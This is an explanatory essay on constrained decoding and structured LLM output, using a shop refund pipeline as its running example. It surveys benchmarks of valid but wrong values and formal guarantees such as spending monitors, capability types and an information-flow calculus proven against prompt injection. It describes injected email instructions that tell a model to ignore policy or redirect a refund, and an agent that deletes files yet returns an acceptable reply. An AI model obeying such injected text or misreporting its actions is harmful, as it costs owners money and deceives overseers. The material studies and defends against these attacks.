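Suppose each reply has two tokens, and the grammar requires an action followed by a number. Without a mask, the model starts with "refund" 60 percent of the time and "reject" the other 40 percent. After "refund", it continues with "denied" 90 percent of the time and "20" the other 10 percent. After "reject", it continues with "0" 90 percent of the time and "because" the other 10 percent.

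| Reply | Model alone | With masking | Model alone, valid replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund denied | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| refund 20 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| reject 0 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| reject because | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Both first tokens can lead to a valid reply, so the mask changes nothing at first, and "refund" keeps its 60 percent probability. After "refund", the mask blocks "denied", and "20" gets all the probability. Masking therefore makes the refund the more likely reply, although the unmasked model gave the valid rejection six times the probability of the valid refund. A customer whom the model would almost certainly have turned away now has a 60 percent chance of receiving 20 dollars, in a validly formatted reply.

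Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, set out to sample from the distribution in the last column, the model's own distribution restricted to valid strings. The correct next-token probabilities for this are

```
q*(t | s) = p(t | s) · c(st) / c(s)
```

where st is the text s with t added, and c(s) is the probability that the model, continuing from s without a mask, ends up with a valid string. In the example, c is 0.1 after "refund" and 0.9 after "reject". At the start it is 0.6 · 0.1 + 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.42. The correct probability of starting with "refund" is therefore 0.6 · 0.1 / 0.42, or about 14 percent.

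In practice nobody can compute c exactly, because it sums over every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' algorithm starts by assuming that c is 1 for every text that can still become valid, which gives ordinary masking. Each sample reveals some of the probability that leads to invalid strings, and the algorithm lowers its estimates accordingly. If the first sample is "refund 20", the estimate after "refund" falls from 1 to 0.1, and the next sample starts with "refund" only 13 percent of the time. The estimates converge on the true values as the number of samples grows, but a shop that takes one sample per email gets only the uncorrected first sample.

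Later methods use the extra computation differently. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula and colleagues (2025) generate several partial answers in parallel, give each a weight, and repeatedly drop those with low weights and copy those with high ones. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) start from a valid answer and regenerate parts of it at random, accepting or rejecting each change so that the answers approach the right distribution. A very simple method is to let the model write freely and discard invalid replies until a valid one appears. This gives exactly the right distribution and takes 1/0.42, or about 2.4, attempts on average in the example, but it becomes impractical when valid replies are rare.

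The corrected distribution isn't always the one the shop wants. Suppose the model had continued with "twenty" instead of "denied". Most of its replies would then have granted the refund. Ordinary masking would have kept the 60 percent, but the correction would have cut it to 14 percent because the model tended to spell out the number. Grammar-aligned decoding preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid strings, but neither method accounts for "refund twenty" and "refund 20" meaning the same thing.

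### Truncated replies, refusals and unsupported schemas

Constrained decoding guarantees a valid string only if generation reaches the end of the grammar. Most callers limit the number of tokens, and if a reply hits the limit, the program receives only the beginning of a valid string. A tolerant parser can make this worse. Suppose the model is writing an amount of 180 and the limit cuts the text off after the 18:

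```
{"action": "refund", "amount": 18
```

Software that repairs JSON by adding the missing bracket would return a refund of 18 dollars, which satisfies the type. Providers normally report why generation stopped, so the shop should check the reason before parsing the output.

A hosted model may refuse a request, in which case the provider returns a refusal that does not follow the schema. If the shop runs its own model with a strict mask, the model cannot refuse, so it must answer "refund" or "reject" even when an email only asks about opening hours. The simplest remedy is to add a third action, such as "ask staff", to the type.

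Providers also support only part of the schema language. When Anthropic launched its structured outputs in late 2025, its documentation listed minimum and maximum values among the unsupported features. An upper limit of 200 in a schema can therefore be dropped before it reaches the decoder, and the shop's own code has to check the reply against it.

If the decoder enforces the limit, it does so by changing the number. Suppose a model writes one digit at a time and would write 900 without constraints. After "90", a grammar for numbers up to 200 blocks another zero, so the amount ends there and the customer is offered 90 dollars. Given 900, the `pay` function would have paid 200, and a parser with the limit in its type would have raised an error. All three results stay within the limit, but only the error would alert the owner to the 900-dollar amount.

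### Imprompt's two-part types

Imprompt is a small programming language for prompts, and its types keep the checkable part apart from the rest. Each custom type pairs a description in natural language with a string constraint, a condition that a program can always decide for any given string. The shop's amount might look like this:

```
Dollars = Ty< "the amount the customer is due, in whole dollars",
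              a whole number from 0 to 200 >
```

The second part makes this a refinement type, which is an ordinary type narrowed by a condition. Here the ordinary type is string, and the condition leaves the 201 strings from "0" to "200". Imprompt has no separate integer type because Wu and colleagues regard everything that passes between a program and a model as a string. The description goes into the prompt, and constrained decoding enforces the condition. The word "due" appears only in the description, so the system doesn't check it.

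The type system ignores the descriptions when it compares types. Wu and colleagues define two types as equivalent if their constraints accept the same strings. A type for "the number of days since delivery" that also runs from 0 to 200 would be equivalent to Dollars, and a program that confused the two would pass the type checker.

Type checking catches some mistakes, such as using a free-text answer as the condition of an if-statement. The checker reports an error, and the programmer has to convert the answer to true or false. But Imprompt allows any conversion. In Wu and colleagues' example, a program prompts a model for the day of the week but requires a Boolean, so the reply has to be "true" or "false". They describe the design as permissive and leave open the problem of when a conversion makes sense.

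Wu and colleagues define two ways of running an Imprompt program that enforce different things. The baseline method turns the whole program into one prompt and derives a single constraint on the final output. For an if-statement, this constraint accepts anything that either branch could print. If the shop's program prints "refund" when a condition holds and "reject" otherwise, the constraint accepts both words, so the model may print "refund" even after evaluating the condition as false. The stepwise method instead queries the model for whether the condition holds, and ordinary code picks the branch. The output then always agrees with the model's answer, though that answer may be wrong.

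A theorem about the baseline method states that any string the method produces satisfies the derived constraint. The strength of this guarantee depends on the program. Wu and colleagues' main example classifies uses of copyrighted material, and one of its branches prints a reason in free text. That branch permits every string, so the constraint for the whole program does too, and the guarantee rules out no output.

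In their experiments too, output of the required form was often wrong. They tested three small models, of up to nine billion parameters, on 276 yes-or-no cases in American tax law. The stepwise method and the baseline both produced a result of the required form every time. When the three models voted, the stepwise method was right in 59 percent of cases, the baseline in 54 percent, and a plain request in English in 53 percent.

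In most of their comparisons, the baseline method did better with constraints than without. But on two of five shorter tasks, tagging parts of speech and adding HTML-style tags, two of the three models did worse with constraints. For example, Phi-3.5 Mini tagged 54 percent of words correctly without constraints and 23 percent with them. This could be the distortion that local masking causes, but Wu and colleagues didn't test for it, and the part-of-speech task had only 13 test cases. On the HTML task, the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 78 percent with a plain request, 28 percent with the stepwise method and zero with the baseline.

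Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the constraints are "purely syntactic" and cannot express a requirement such as Shakespearean style. Imprompt also lacks records, values with several named fields. The shop would have to ask for the action and the amount separately, and the types could not express a rule connecting them, such as requiring a rejection to have an amount of zero.

### Other libraries

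*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber et al., 2025) describes a pattern that most of these libraries follow, including DSPy, Instructor and BAML. The program turns its data into text for the prompt, the model returns a string, and an optional schema determines how the string becomes data again. The libraries mainly differ in how they handle a reply that doesn't fit the schema. Instructor, which also uses Pydantic types, can send the validation error back to the model and request another attempt, but this requires extra model calls. BAML, a separate small language for model calls, has a parser that tries to recover the intended data from slightly malformed replies, but the parser may guess wrong.

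Cheng and colleagues also tested a program of this kind on questions about a small network of 25 research papers and their citations. The program's schema required lists of whole numbers, but the program passed only a third of the tests. To add one citation, the model had to write out the entire network again, which gave it many chances to make a mistake. In their own system, Nightjar, a model can read and change the program's variables directly. Using Nightjar raised the pass rate to 83 percent, though the program took more than twice as long. The schema still had the advantage of confining the model's influence to the values it returned. A shop that gave a model direct access to its variables would have to make sure the cap was not among them.

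### Which wrong refunds pass

The table uses the example of the customer who is due 20 dollars for a broken lamp. It compares the DSPy signature above, which states the limits only in the prompt, with a version that puts them in a Pydantic type.

| Model's decision | Limits in the prompt | Limits in the type |
|---|---|---|
| "Please give her the money back" | error | error |
| refund, "a fair sum" | error | error |
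| refund, −50 | passes | error |
| refund, 900 | passes | error |
| refund, 180 | passes | passes |
| refund, 2 | passes | passes |
| reject, 0 | passes | passes |
| refund, 20 | passes | passes |

Only the last row shows a correct decision. Scotti and colleagues distinguish structural guarantees from faithfulness and factuality, which those guarantees don't cover. Faithfulness means agreement with the text the model was given, and factuality means agreement with the world. If the email says that the lamp cost 20 dollars and the model returns 180, the answer is unfaithful. If the customer invented the broken lamp, a refund of 20 dollars may be faithful to the email and still be wrong. The type also accepts a second refund for the same lamp, and a refund that the model grants because it followed an instruction in the email to ignore the shop's policy.

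Even with enforced limits, the type allows 402 decisions, since there are two actions and 201 possible amounts for each. The shop can reduce this number by looking up the lamp's price in its order records and setting the upper limit for this email to that price, 20 dollars. That leaves 42 decisions and rules out every overpayment on a genuine claim. Like the 200-dollar cap, this limit must not depend on the email's contents. But a customer whose lamp is intact can still get 20 dollars, since the shop can't tell from the price whether the lamp is broken.

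## How often is a correctly typed answer wrong?

The shop's type allows 402 decisions about the broken lamp, and only one of them is right. Measuring how often a model picks a wrong one requires a set of cases with known answers. Several researchers built such sets in 2026 and scored the form and content of each reply separately.

### Valid objects with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema, and compared their replies with answers that human reviewers had prepared. In one case, two passages describe the film directors Hal Ashby, an American, and Ciro Ippolito, an Italian. The question is whether they have the same nationality. The reply must list both directors with their nationalities, answer true or false, and give a reason.

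GPT-5.4, which came first overall, produced output that matched the schema 99.3 percent of the time. Its value accuracy was 79.8 percent, but only 46.9 percent of its objects were entirely correct, because one wrong value makes the whole object wrong. For example, if an object has four values and each is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only 41 percent of the time.

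The results depended heavily on where the text came from. For each source, the table lists the model with the best value accuracy and gives both scores in percent.

| Source | Cases | Best model | Passed the schema | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 97.2 | 83.0 |
| Scanned documents (images) | 209 | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5 | 67.2 |
| Meetings (audio) | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 23.7 |

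The models received transcripts of the scans and meetings, so the differences don't reflect how well the models process images or audio. The meeting transcripts were about eight times as long as the Wikipedia passages.

Some of the errors are harmless, because Singh and colleagues count a value as correct only if it matches exactly. "First of December" is marked wrong if the expected value is "December 1st", and a correct list in a different order also loses marks. Other errors are real, as when one model returned "25 to 35" for a product's target age that a meeting had set at "15 to 35 years". On a second score, which gives credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 gets 86.9 percent overall and Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 46.4 percent on meetings. This score is sometimes too generous, giving "25 to 35" more than half marks. The true error rates are therefore uncertain, particularly for meetings, where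 many values are phrases that could be worded in several ways.

Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning where the provider allowed it, and the models might do better with it on. They estimate that about 3 percent of their own answers for the Wikipedia passages are wrong. They work for the company that makes Interfaze-Beta, one of the ranked models, though it came sixth.

Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, found a similar gap with office emails, which are closer to what the shop receives. They had GPT-4o turn 995 finished records into emails about matters such as sick leave and equipment loans, and checked the results by hand. Then 22 open models and GPT-4o had to recover the records from the emails. GPT-4o and the best open model, Gemma 3 27B, both scored 0.96 out of 1 on individual fields, but only about half of the records they produced were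 entirely correct. None of GPT-4o's imperfect records lacked a field, and 96 percent of them contained a wrong value. Exact matching is also a strict test here for some fields, such as the description of a computer problem.

### Orders that a restaurant should refuse

In these tests, a wrong value only lowers the score. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) studies a task more like the shop's, in which a program would act on the reply. A customer orders food in ordinary language, and the model returns an object containing the items, any allergies or diets, and a decision to accept the order, ask for clarification or reject the order as unsafe. Li wrote 300 orders for a seven-item menu, with fixed rules that determine the right object for each. Four models handled every order twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider also enforcing it.

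Li's main measure, semantic success, requires the right decision and exactly the right items, allergies and diets. An unsafe acceptance occurs when the model accepts an order that conflicts with an allergy or diet or includes something the restaurant doesn't sell. For example, one customer wrote "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries." Qwen3 30B should have rejected the order, but it accepted fries with cheese sauce and returned an object that satisfied the schema.

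| Model | Schema enforced | Valid (%) | Semantic success (%) | Unsafe acceptance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | no | 100 | 83.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | yes | 100 | 81.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | no | 100 | 31.3 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | yes | 100 | 30.7 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 68.7 | 31.7 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 100 | 36.0 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | no | 91.7 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | 100 | 2.0 | 41.7 |

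With enforcement, all of Gemma 2 2B's objects were valid, and it made the right decision on 61 percent of the orders. That is higher than its other scores, but a program that accepted every order would score 60 percent, because six of Li's ten categories consist of orders that the restaurant should accept. Gemma behaved almost like such a program.

When the provider enforced the schema, GPT-OSS failed on almost a fifth of the orders but accepted no unsafe ones. It nearly always made the right decision, so most of its failures were in other parts of the object. Some of these may be minor, since leaving out a default size counts as a failure. The percentages don't predict results in a real restaurant, because Li used invented orders, a tiny menu and a single prompt, and included a far higher share of unacceptable orders than a restaurant would normally get.

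### What enforcing the schema changes

Once a decoder enforces the schema, a valid reply is no evidence that the answer is right, because wrong replies are valid too. With enforcement, GPT-OSS succeeds on 81.3 percent of the orders, and knowing that a reply is valid doesn't change that figure. Without enforcement, validity is weak evidence. Llama 3.1 8B produced a valid object for 68.7 percent of the orders and a correct one for 31.7 percent. If all correct objects were valid, a valid object was correct 46 percent of the time.

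Enforcement did give Llama a valid object for every order, and it reduced unsafe acceptances by small but statistically significant amounts for both Llama and Gemma.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026), a test of five small models on 14 tasks, shows more clearly which errors constrained decoding can repair. Two models wrote the prices on a receipt as text, for instance with a dollar sign. When the decoder allowed only numbers, they wrote the right numbers, and their score on this task rose from zero to 100 percent. Another task required a web search and an email. The smallest model produced only the search, with or without constrained decoding, because the schema accepted a list with a single call. A slightly larger model produced both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

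The same kind of repair helps when a model has to choose a tool. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) reports that restricting the output to the names of the available tools makes small models much more accurate by removing malformed replies.

Enforcement has a mixed effect on the content of more complicated objects. Singh and colleagues compared three models on the meeting transcripts, and enforcement changed their value accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. In Tenckhoff and colleagues' test, adding enforcement to the same prompt reduced failed outputs across the 22 open models from 1,597 to 18, but wrong or superfluous values rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Part of this rise occurs because values in a reply that can't be parsed aren't counted as wrong. But some answers that had been right also became wrong, since GPT-4o returned 473 imperfect objects without enforcement and 555 with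 it.

### Does a required format make models reason worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started a dispute about whether requiring a format makes answers less accurate. In its experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76 percent of a set of school maths problems in plain text, but 49 percent when the prompt prescribed a JSON schema. On classification tasks, JSON often helped, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers. One cause of the losses was the order of the output. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not improve the answer.

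Kurt replied in November 2024 with *Say What You Mean*, published on the blog of .txt, a company that sells structured generation. Kurt objected that Tam and colleagues had not compared the constrained and unconstrained settings fairly.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the accuracy lost by requesting a format in the prompt from the accuracy lost by enforcing it with constrained decoding. Six open models answered 61.5 percent of maths, science and logic questions correctly in free text, 57.3 percent when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7 percent when constrained decoding also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second call recovered most of the lost accuracy.

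Three newer commercial models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt requested a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 percentage points in maths when the decoder enforced an XML grammar. Its answer field contained text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports that another of the three, Claude Haiku 4.5, fell from 88.7 to 52.5 percent on hard maths problems when the prompt required a long JSON schema. About half of the JSON replies had hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. The model scored 84.0 percent with a limit of 8,192 tokens and 90.3 percent with a short schema, so the long schema and the tight limit probably explain most of the conflict with Lee and colleagues' result. The same long schema made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on 133 competition problems, but a difference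 of seven problems could be chance.

Fan's results for GPT-4o are the most relevant to the shop. The model solved 56 percent of the problems in free text, 17 percent with a schema that had only an answer field, and 59 percent with a schema that also had a reasoning field. The shop's signature has no reasoning field, so the owner could add one before the action or use a model that reasons before it replies.

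*Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) tested decoders that enforce a schema token by token, which Fan did not, and attributes most of the accuracy loss to them. Requesting JSON changed the accuracy of three open models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The same Llama model accepted fewer unsafe orders under enforcement in Li's test, so the effect depends on the task as well as the model.

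Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Constrained Decoding*. In their tests of eleven open models, enforcement matched or beat free decoding when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4 percent, came from constraints that contain knowledge about the answer, such as the fact that joining the last letters of eight names gives exactly eight letters. The shop's idea of capping a refund at the lamp's price is one such constraint.

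They also prove that masking cannot make the correct answer less likely. Let P(y*) be the model's probability of writing the correct answer y*, and let Z_t be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step t on the way to y*. Then

```
P_masked(y*) = P(y*) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · ... · Z_T) ≥ P(y*)
```

because no Z_t is greater than 1. The theorem assumes that the grammar permits the correct answer and that the model's reasoning is already fixed, so it does not cover a format that disrupts the reasoning. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong.

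Masking can cost the shop money even where the theorem applies. Suppose the customer in the earlier masking example deserves no refund. Masking raised the share of the correct reply, "reject 0", from 36 to 40 percent, as the theorem requires, but it also raised the share of "refund 20", a wrong payment, from 6 to 60 percent. Without the mask, the other 58 percent of replies were malformed and led to no payment. To know whether enforcement helps, a shop therefore has to count wrong payments and malformed replies separately.

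## What can be proved about a pipeline whatever the model returns?

The proof that the program never pays more than 200 dollars for one email doesn't rely on any facts about the model, whereas a measured error rate applies only to the model and prompt that were tested. The same method can prove much more than a payment cap, but it can't prove that the model's answers are right.

### The model as an unknown source of strings

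Let x be the email, let r₁, ..., rₙ be the strings that the model returns during a run, and let run(x, r₁, ..., rₙ) be everything the program then does. A model-independent guarantee has the form

```
for every email x and every list of replies r₁, ..., rₙ:
    run(x, r₁, ..., rₙ) satisfies P
```

The model's distribution does not appear, so P holds even if an attacker has chosen that distribution.

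Nobody can prove, for all models, that the program pays only customers who deserve a refund, even if the shop has settled who deserves one. A model that answers (refund, 20) to every email makes the program pay an undeserving customer. More generally, a program that gave the right answer with every model would also give it with a model that always returned the empty string, so it would not need a model. Code that can detect a wrong answer can block it, but the guarantee then comes from the code.

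One can prove limits on how the program uses the model's strings: where data may go, which operations the program may call and how much it may spend. For an agent, a program in which the model chooses which tools to call, these limits matter at least as much as the answer. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), an article on a talk by the computer scientist Erik Meijer, points out that an agent can delete files and then return an acceptable sentence. Meijer wants the model to return a plan instead, which other software inspects before anything happens.

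In the article's example, a plan can read a file, delete a file or finish with an answer. The policy has rules permitting reading and finishing, but none for deletion. One plan reads a file and reports its length. To prove that this plan deletes nothing, one must show that its remaining steps delete nothing, whatever the file contains. A proof can treat a model's replies in the same way as the file's unknown contents. The proof does not establish that the agent should have read the file, and it holds only if the software executing the plan does only what the plan specifies.

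### Spending caps and permissions

The shop's cap covers only one payment at a time. A monitor, which is ordinary code between the program and the payment service, can also limit the sum of all payments by keeping a running total. With a budget of 1,000 dollars a day, its rule is

```
allow a payment of a dollars  if and only if  total so far + a ≤ 1,000
```

The total starts the day at zero, and no allowed payment can raise it above 1,000, so it never exceeds 1,000, whatever the model returns.

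*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a general version of this. Its contracts can limit an agent's targets, kinds of action, budgets and disclosures, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the core theorems. The guarantee holds however hostile the agent is, provided that every action passes through the monitor before it takes effect. If the shop's agent could also reach the payment service through a command line, the guarantee would not apply to those payments. It also does not cover the contents of permitted messages or mistakes in the contract.

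Any violation of such a contract occurs after finitely many actions, so a monitor can prevent it by refusing the action that would complete it. But refusing actions cannot ensure that the pipeline does what it should. A monitor that blocked every payment would also keep spending within the budget, but no customer who deserved a refund would get one.

Permissions can also be part of a programming language. A capability is a value that a program must hold in order to use some resource, such as the payment service. In *LACUNA* (2026), a model writes code to fill gaps in a program, and the code that fills a gap can use only the capabilities available there. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses an experimental feature of Scala 3, in which a value's type lists the capabilities it may use. A restricted mode removes features such as unsafe casts, which could hide a capability from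 the compiler.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, prove a theorem that covers many such policies at once. If a programming language's type system guarantees a property for every program it accepts, the property still holds when a model writes parts of the program at run time, provided each part passes the type checker before it runs. The proof treats the model as an arbitrary function from prompts to programs. It replaces each model call with code that calls this function, checks the resulting program and runs it. The whole system is then an ordinary program in the original language, so the original guarantee applies.

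One of their tests comes close to proving answers right. An agent had to compile bibliographies, and the one function that could write to the file accepted only records fetched from the computer science database DBLP. None of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or DOI, while a conventional agent got 19 of 1,002 wrong. But the type guarantees only that the record comes from DBLP, so the agent could still cite a paper on the wrong topic. The shop could use the same method to ensure that the lamp's price comes only from its order records.

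### Conversations and labels in the LLMbda calculus

Data flow is harder to control than spending, because a model can carry information from anything it reads into anything it writes. In a prompt injection, text that the program treats as data contains an instruction and the model obeys it. The customer's email might tell the model to send the refund to someone else's account. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, prove a limit on what such text can influence. Their proof concerns the LLMbda calculus, which extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions, with a conversation. The conversation is the list of messages exchanged with the model so far, and a program can use it in five ways:

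- `send e` computes the value of e and adds it to the conversation as a prompt.
- `recv` draws a reply from the model's distribution for the whole conversation, adds it, parses it and runs the result. The reply may be a number or a piece of code.
- `@e` stands for a send followed by a recv.
- `fork e` computes e with a copy of the conversation and then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

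In one example, a program gives the model long instructions for extracting British postcodes and then handles three addresses, each in its own fork. Every fork starts with the instructions, and no address can affect how the program handles the next. A fork that begins with `clear` is isolated in both directions, because the model sees only one prompt and its reply never enters the main conversation.

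Every value also carries a label, a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret. An empty label means the value is trusted and public. When a program combines two values, the result gets the letters of both. A conversation carries the labels of everything sent to it, and each reply inherits them. If untrusted data decides whether a piece of code runs, whatever that code computes is also untrusted. The calculus tracks this with a label for the current point in the program, written pc. `assert` stops the program if a value has a label that the policy does not permit.

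The shop could use these as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

```
ask p    =  fork (clear; @p)

claim    =  ask ("How much is this customer claiming? " + email)    {U}
amount   =  max(0, min(claim, 200))                                 {U}
account  =  the account on the order record                         {}

assert that account is trusted
send_money account amount
```

The amount is supposed to depend on the email, so the program lets it be untrusted and relies on the cap, while the assertion ensures that the account does not depend on the email. The program needs the quarantine because the email would otherwise enter the main conversation and make every later reply untrusted. It also has to call `send_money` for every email, with an amount of 0 for a rejection. If it made the call only after a decision based on the claim, the account would count as untrusted at that point and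 the assertion would stop the program.

### The meaning of a program

The calculus defines what a program means by adding up probabilities. For a starting conversation C and a program e, the probability of ending with conversation C′ and value V is

```
⟦pc ⊢ C, e⟧(C′, V)  =  Σ_s  probability of s
```

where the sum runs over all lists of replies s that lead to that ending. Garby and colleagues illustrate this with a program that prompts the model for two flips of a coin that lands heads 30 percent of the time, and counts the heads. If each flip has its own fork and the model follows the instruction exactly, the result is 2 with probability 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.09 and 0 with probability 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49. Two lists of replies lead to the result 1, each with probability 0.21, so its probability is 0.42.

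These numbers add up to 1, but some programs run forever or stop at a failed assertion. Such runs have no result, so the probabilities of the results add up to less than 1. The meaning of a program is therefore a subdistribution, which is like a probability distribution except that its total may be below 1.

### The noninterference theorem

Noninterference compares two runs of a program that differ only in data an observer cannot see. An observer at level m sees the values whose labels contain no letters outside m. At level {S}, the observer sees all trusted data, whether public or secret, and nothing untrusted. Garby and colleagues write e₀ ~ₘ e₁ if two programs differ only inside values invisible at level m. The shop's program with one email is related in this way to the same program with another email at level {S}.

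Garby and colleagues require the two programs to produce compatible subdistributions over the results visible to the observer. Subdistributions μ and ν are compatible, written μ ⌣ ν, if some subdistribution ω gives every result at least as much probability as each of them does. Requiring equal probabilities would be too strict, because an untrusted value can make a program stop. For example, if the model answers the question about the claim with a word instead of a number, there may be no payment.

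Suppose a program uses a trusted prompt to choose between letter A and letter B while an untrusted email is present. The table shows the probability of each outcome for three emails.

| Outcome | Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Letter B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| No result | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Emails 1 and 2 are compatible. An ω that covers both needs 0.6 for letter A and 0.4 for letter B, which adds up to 1. One can explain the difference by a program that always favours letter A by 60 to 40 but stops in different runs. Emails 1 and 3 would need 0.6 and 0.9, or 1.5 in total, so no ω exists, and the third email must have changed the choice itself. With the notation ⟦...⟧ₘ for what an observer at level m sees of the results, the theorem is

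```
if  C₀ ~ₘ C₁  and  e₀ ~ₘ e₁   then   ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ  ⌣  ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ
```

The guarantee holds at every level m, for every model, and for every program that does not use the relabelling construct `endorse`, including programs that run code written by the model. In the shop's program, the email can reduce or prevent the payment but cannot influence which account passes the assertion.

The exception for stopping is a weakness, since the first two emails lead to different mixtures of letters. Garby and colleagues prove that the two subdistributions can differ by at most the average probability of getting no result. In the example, the difference and the bound are both 0.3. If a program always finishes, the subdistributions must be identical. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but found that this definition was wrong because it would reject emails 1 and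 2. Letter A makes up six sevenths of the finished runs for one email and three sevenths for the other.

### How the proof works

Proving compatibility requires finding a suitable ω. Garby and colleagues build one by defining a second way of running programs. It follows the normal rules until a label contains something the observer cannot see, then skips that part of the computation and leaves an empty placeholder. They prove three facts about this way of running programs.

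1. For every result the observer can see, skipping gives at least as much probability as running normally. Skipped code can't get stuck, so skipping can only add finished runs.
2. Two programs that differ only in invisible data get the same subdistribution, because the rules never look at the data in which they differ.
3. The probabilities still add up to at most 1.

If μ₀ and μ₁ describe the two normal runs and ω₀ and ω₁ the skipping ones, then

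```
μ₀  ≤  ω₀  =  ω₁  ≥  μ₁
```

so ω₀ covers both, and they are compatible. An earlier proof by Smith and Alpízar, for a simpler language, deleted the invisible parts from the program's text before running it. That is impossible here, because a model may write some of the code during the run.

### The interpreter and its assumptions

A theorem about a calculus would be of little use to the shop if the software running its program followed slightly different rules. Garby and colleagues wrote their interpreter in Lean and proved that it matches the calculus. The interpreter gets the model's replies from an oracle, a table with an entry for each pair of a call number and a conversation. They also proved that if the entries are drawn at random from the model's distribution, the interpreter's results have exactly the probabilities that the calculus assigns to them. In live use, each entry comes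 from a network request to a real model. Lean cannot check that part and treats it as an unknown but fixed function.

The mathematical model assumes that the distribution of replies depends only on the conversation the program sends, and that separate draws are independent. It assumes nothing about what a reply parses to. If a hostile email leads the language model to return hostile code, the code runs with the label of the conversation it came from, so everything it computes is untrusted.

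Memory on the provider's side would break the first assumption. `clear` empties the program's own list of messages. If the provider also kept notes on the shop's earlier requests and added them to later prompts, a call made after `clear` could depend on a customer's email, but its reply would carry no U. The proof would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to the shop's system. Batching on a busy server also violates the assumption, though only slightly and in ways a customer would find hard to exploit.

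The calculus also treats every tool and data source as part of the program. Someone has to label the sources correctly and put assertions before the operations that matter. If the shop labelled its customers' emails as trusted, the theorem would still hold but would give the shop no protection.

Provenance labels are older than this proof, and several systems use them without a proof. Garby and colleagues report that such systems have leaked data they were supposed to confine.

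### What endorsement gives up

Sometimes untrusted data has to influence a trusted operation. For example, the shop might want to put the product type, which the model reads from the email, into the subject line of a message that accepts only trusted text. The calculus allows this with `endorse`, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. After that, the theorem no longer limits how the email may influence that value.

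How much influence endorsement gives the sender depends on how many values the program accepts. If it accepts only eight product types, the sender of the email can choose among eight subject lines, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits of influence. A ten-digit account number carries about 33 bits, enough for the sender to name any account. Garby and colleagues show how to limit endorsement to a fixed list of values, but this rules out the account numbers and amounts that their own agent needs to endorse. When a user tells the agent to pay the bill in a file, the user decides to trust the file, and no theorem can justify that decision.

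The researchers prove that secret data cannot influence public results, except through whether the program finishes, even if the program relabels untrusted data as trusted any number of times and an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. `endorse` has no effect in code that runs under an untrusted label, so code from an email cannot use it to mark itself as trusted. A chain of endorsements can get around this restriction, because code built from data that the program has already endorsed runs as trusted. The researchers suggest marking endorsed values and refusing to endorse them twice, but they have not yet formally defined what this would guarantee.

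### Results on the AgentDojo banking tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and places hostile instructions in the data they read. Its banking part combines 16 tasks with nine attacks. For this part, Garby and colleagues used their calculus to write an agent called Randori. Randori first writes a program for the user's task and tests it on invented data, revising it until it runs without errors. It runs the program on real data only after writing the final version. If Randori repaired its code after errors on real data, the repaired code would be untrusted.

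They compared it with CaMeL, an earlier system that also has one model write the program and a second, quarantined model read untrusted data. CaMeL can run with or without policy checks on its tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with 95 percent confidence intervals, and the number of successful attacks.

| System | Model | No attack | Under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
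| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0 ± 18.9 | 65.0 ± 6.7 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0 ± 20.0 | 63.4 ± 6.8 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6 ± 22.0 | 59.5 ± 6.2 | 0 of 432 |
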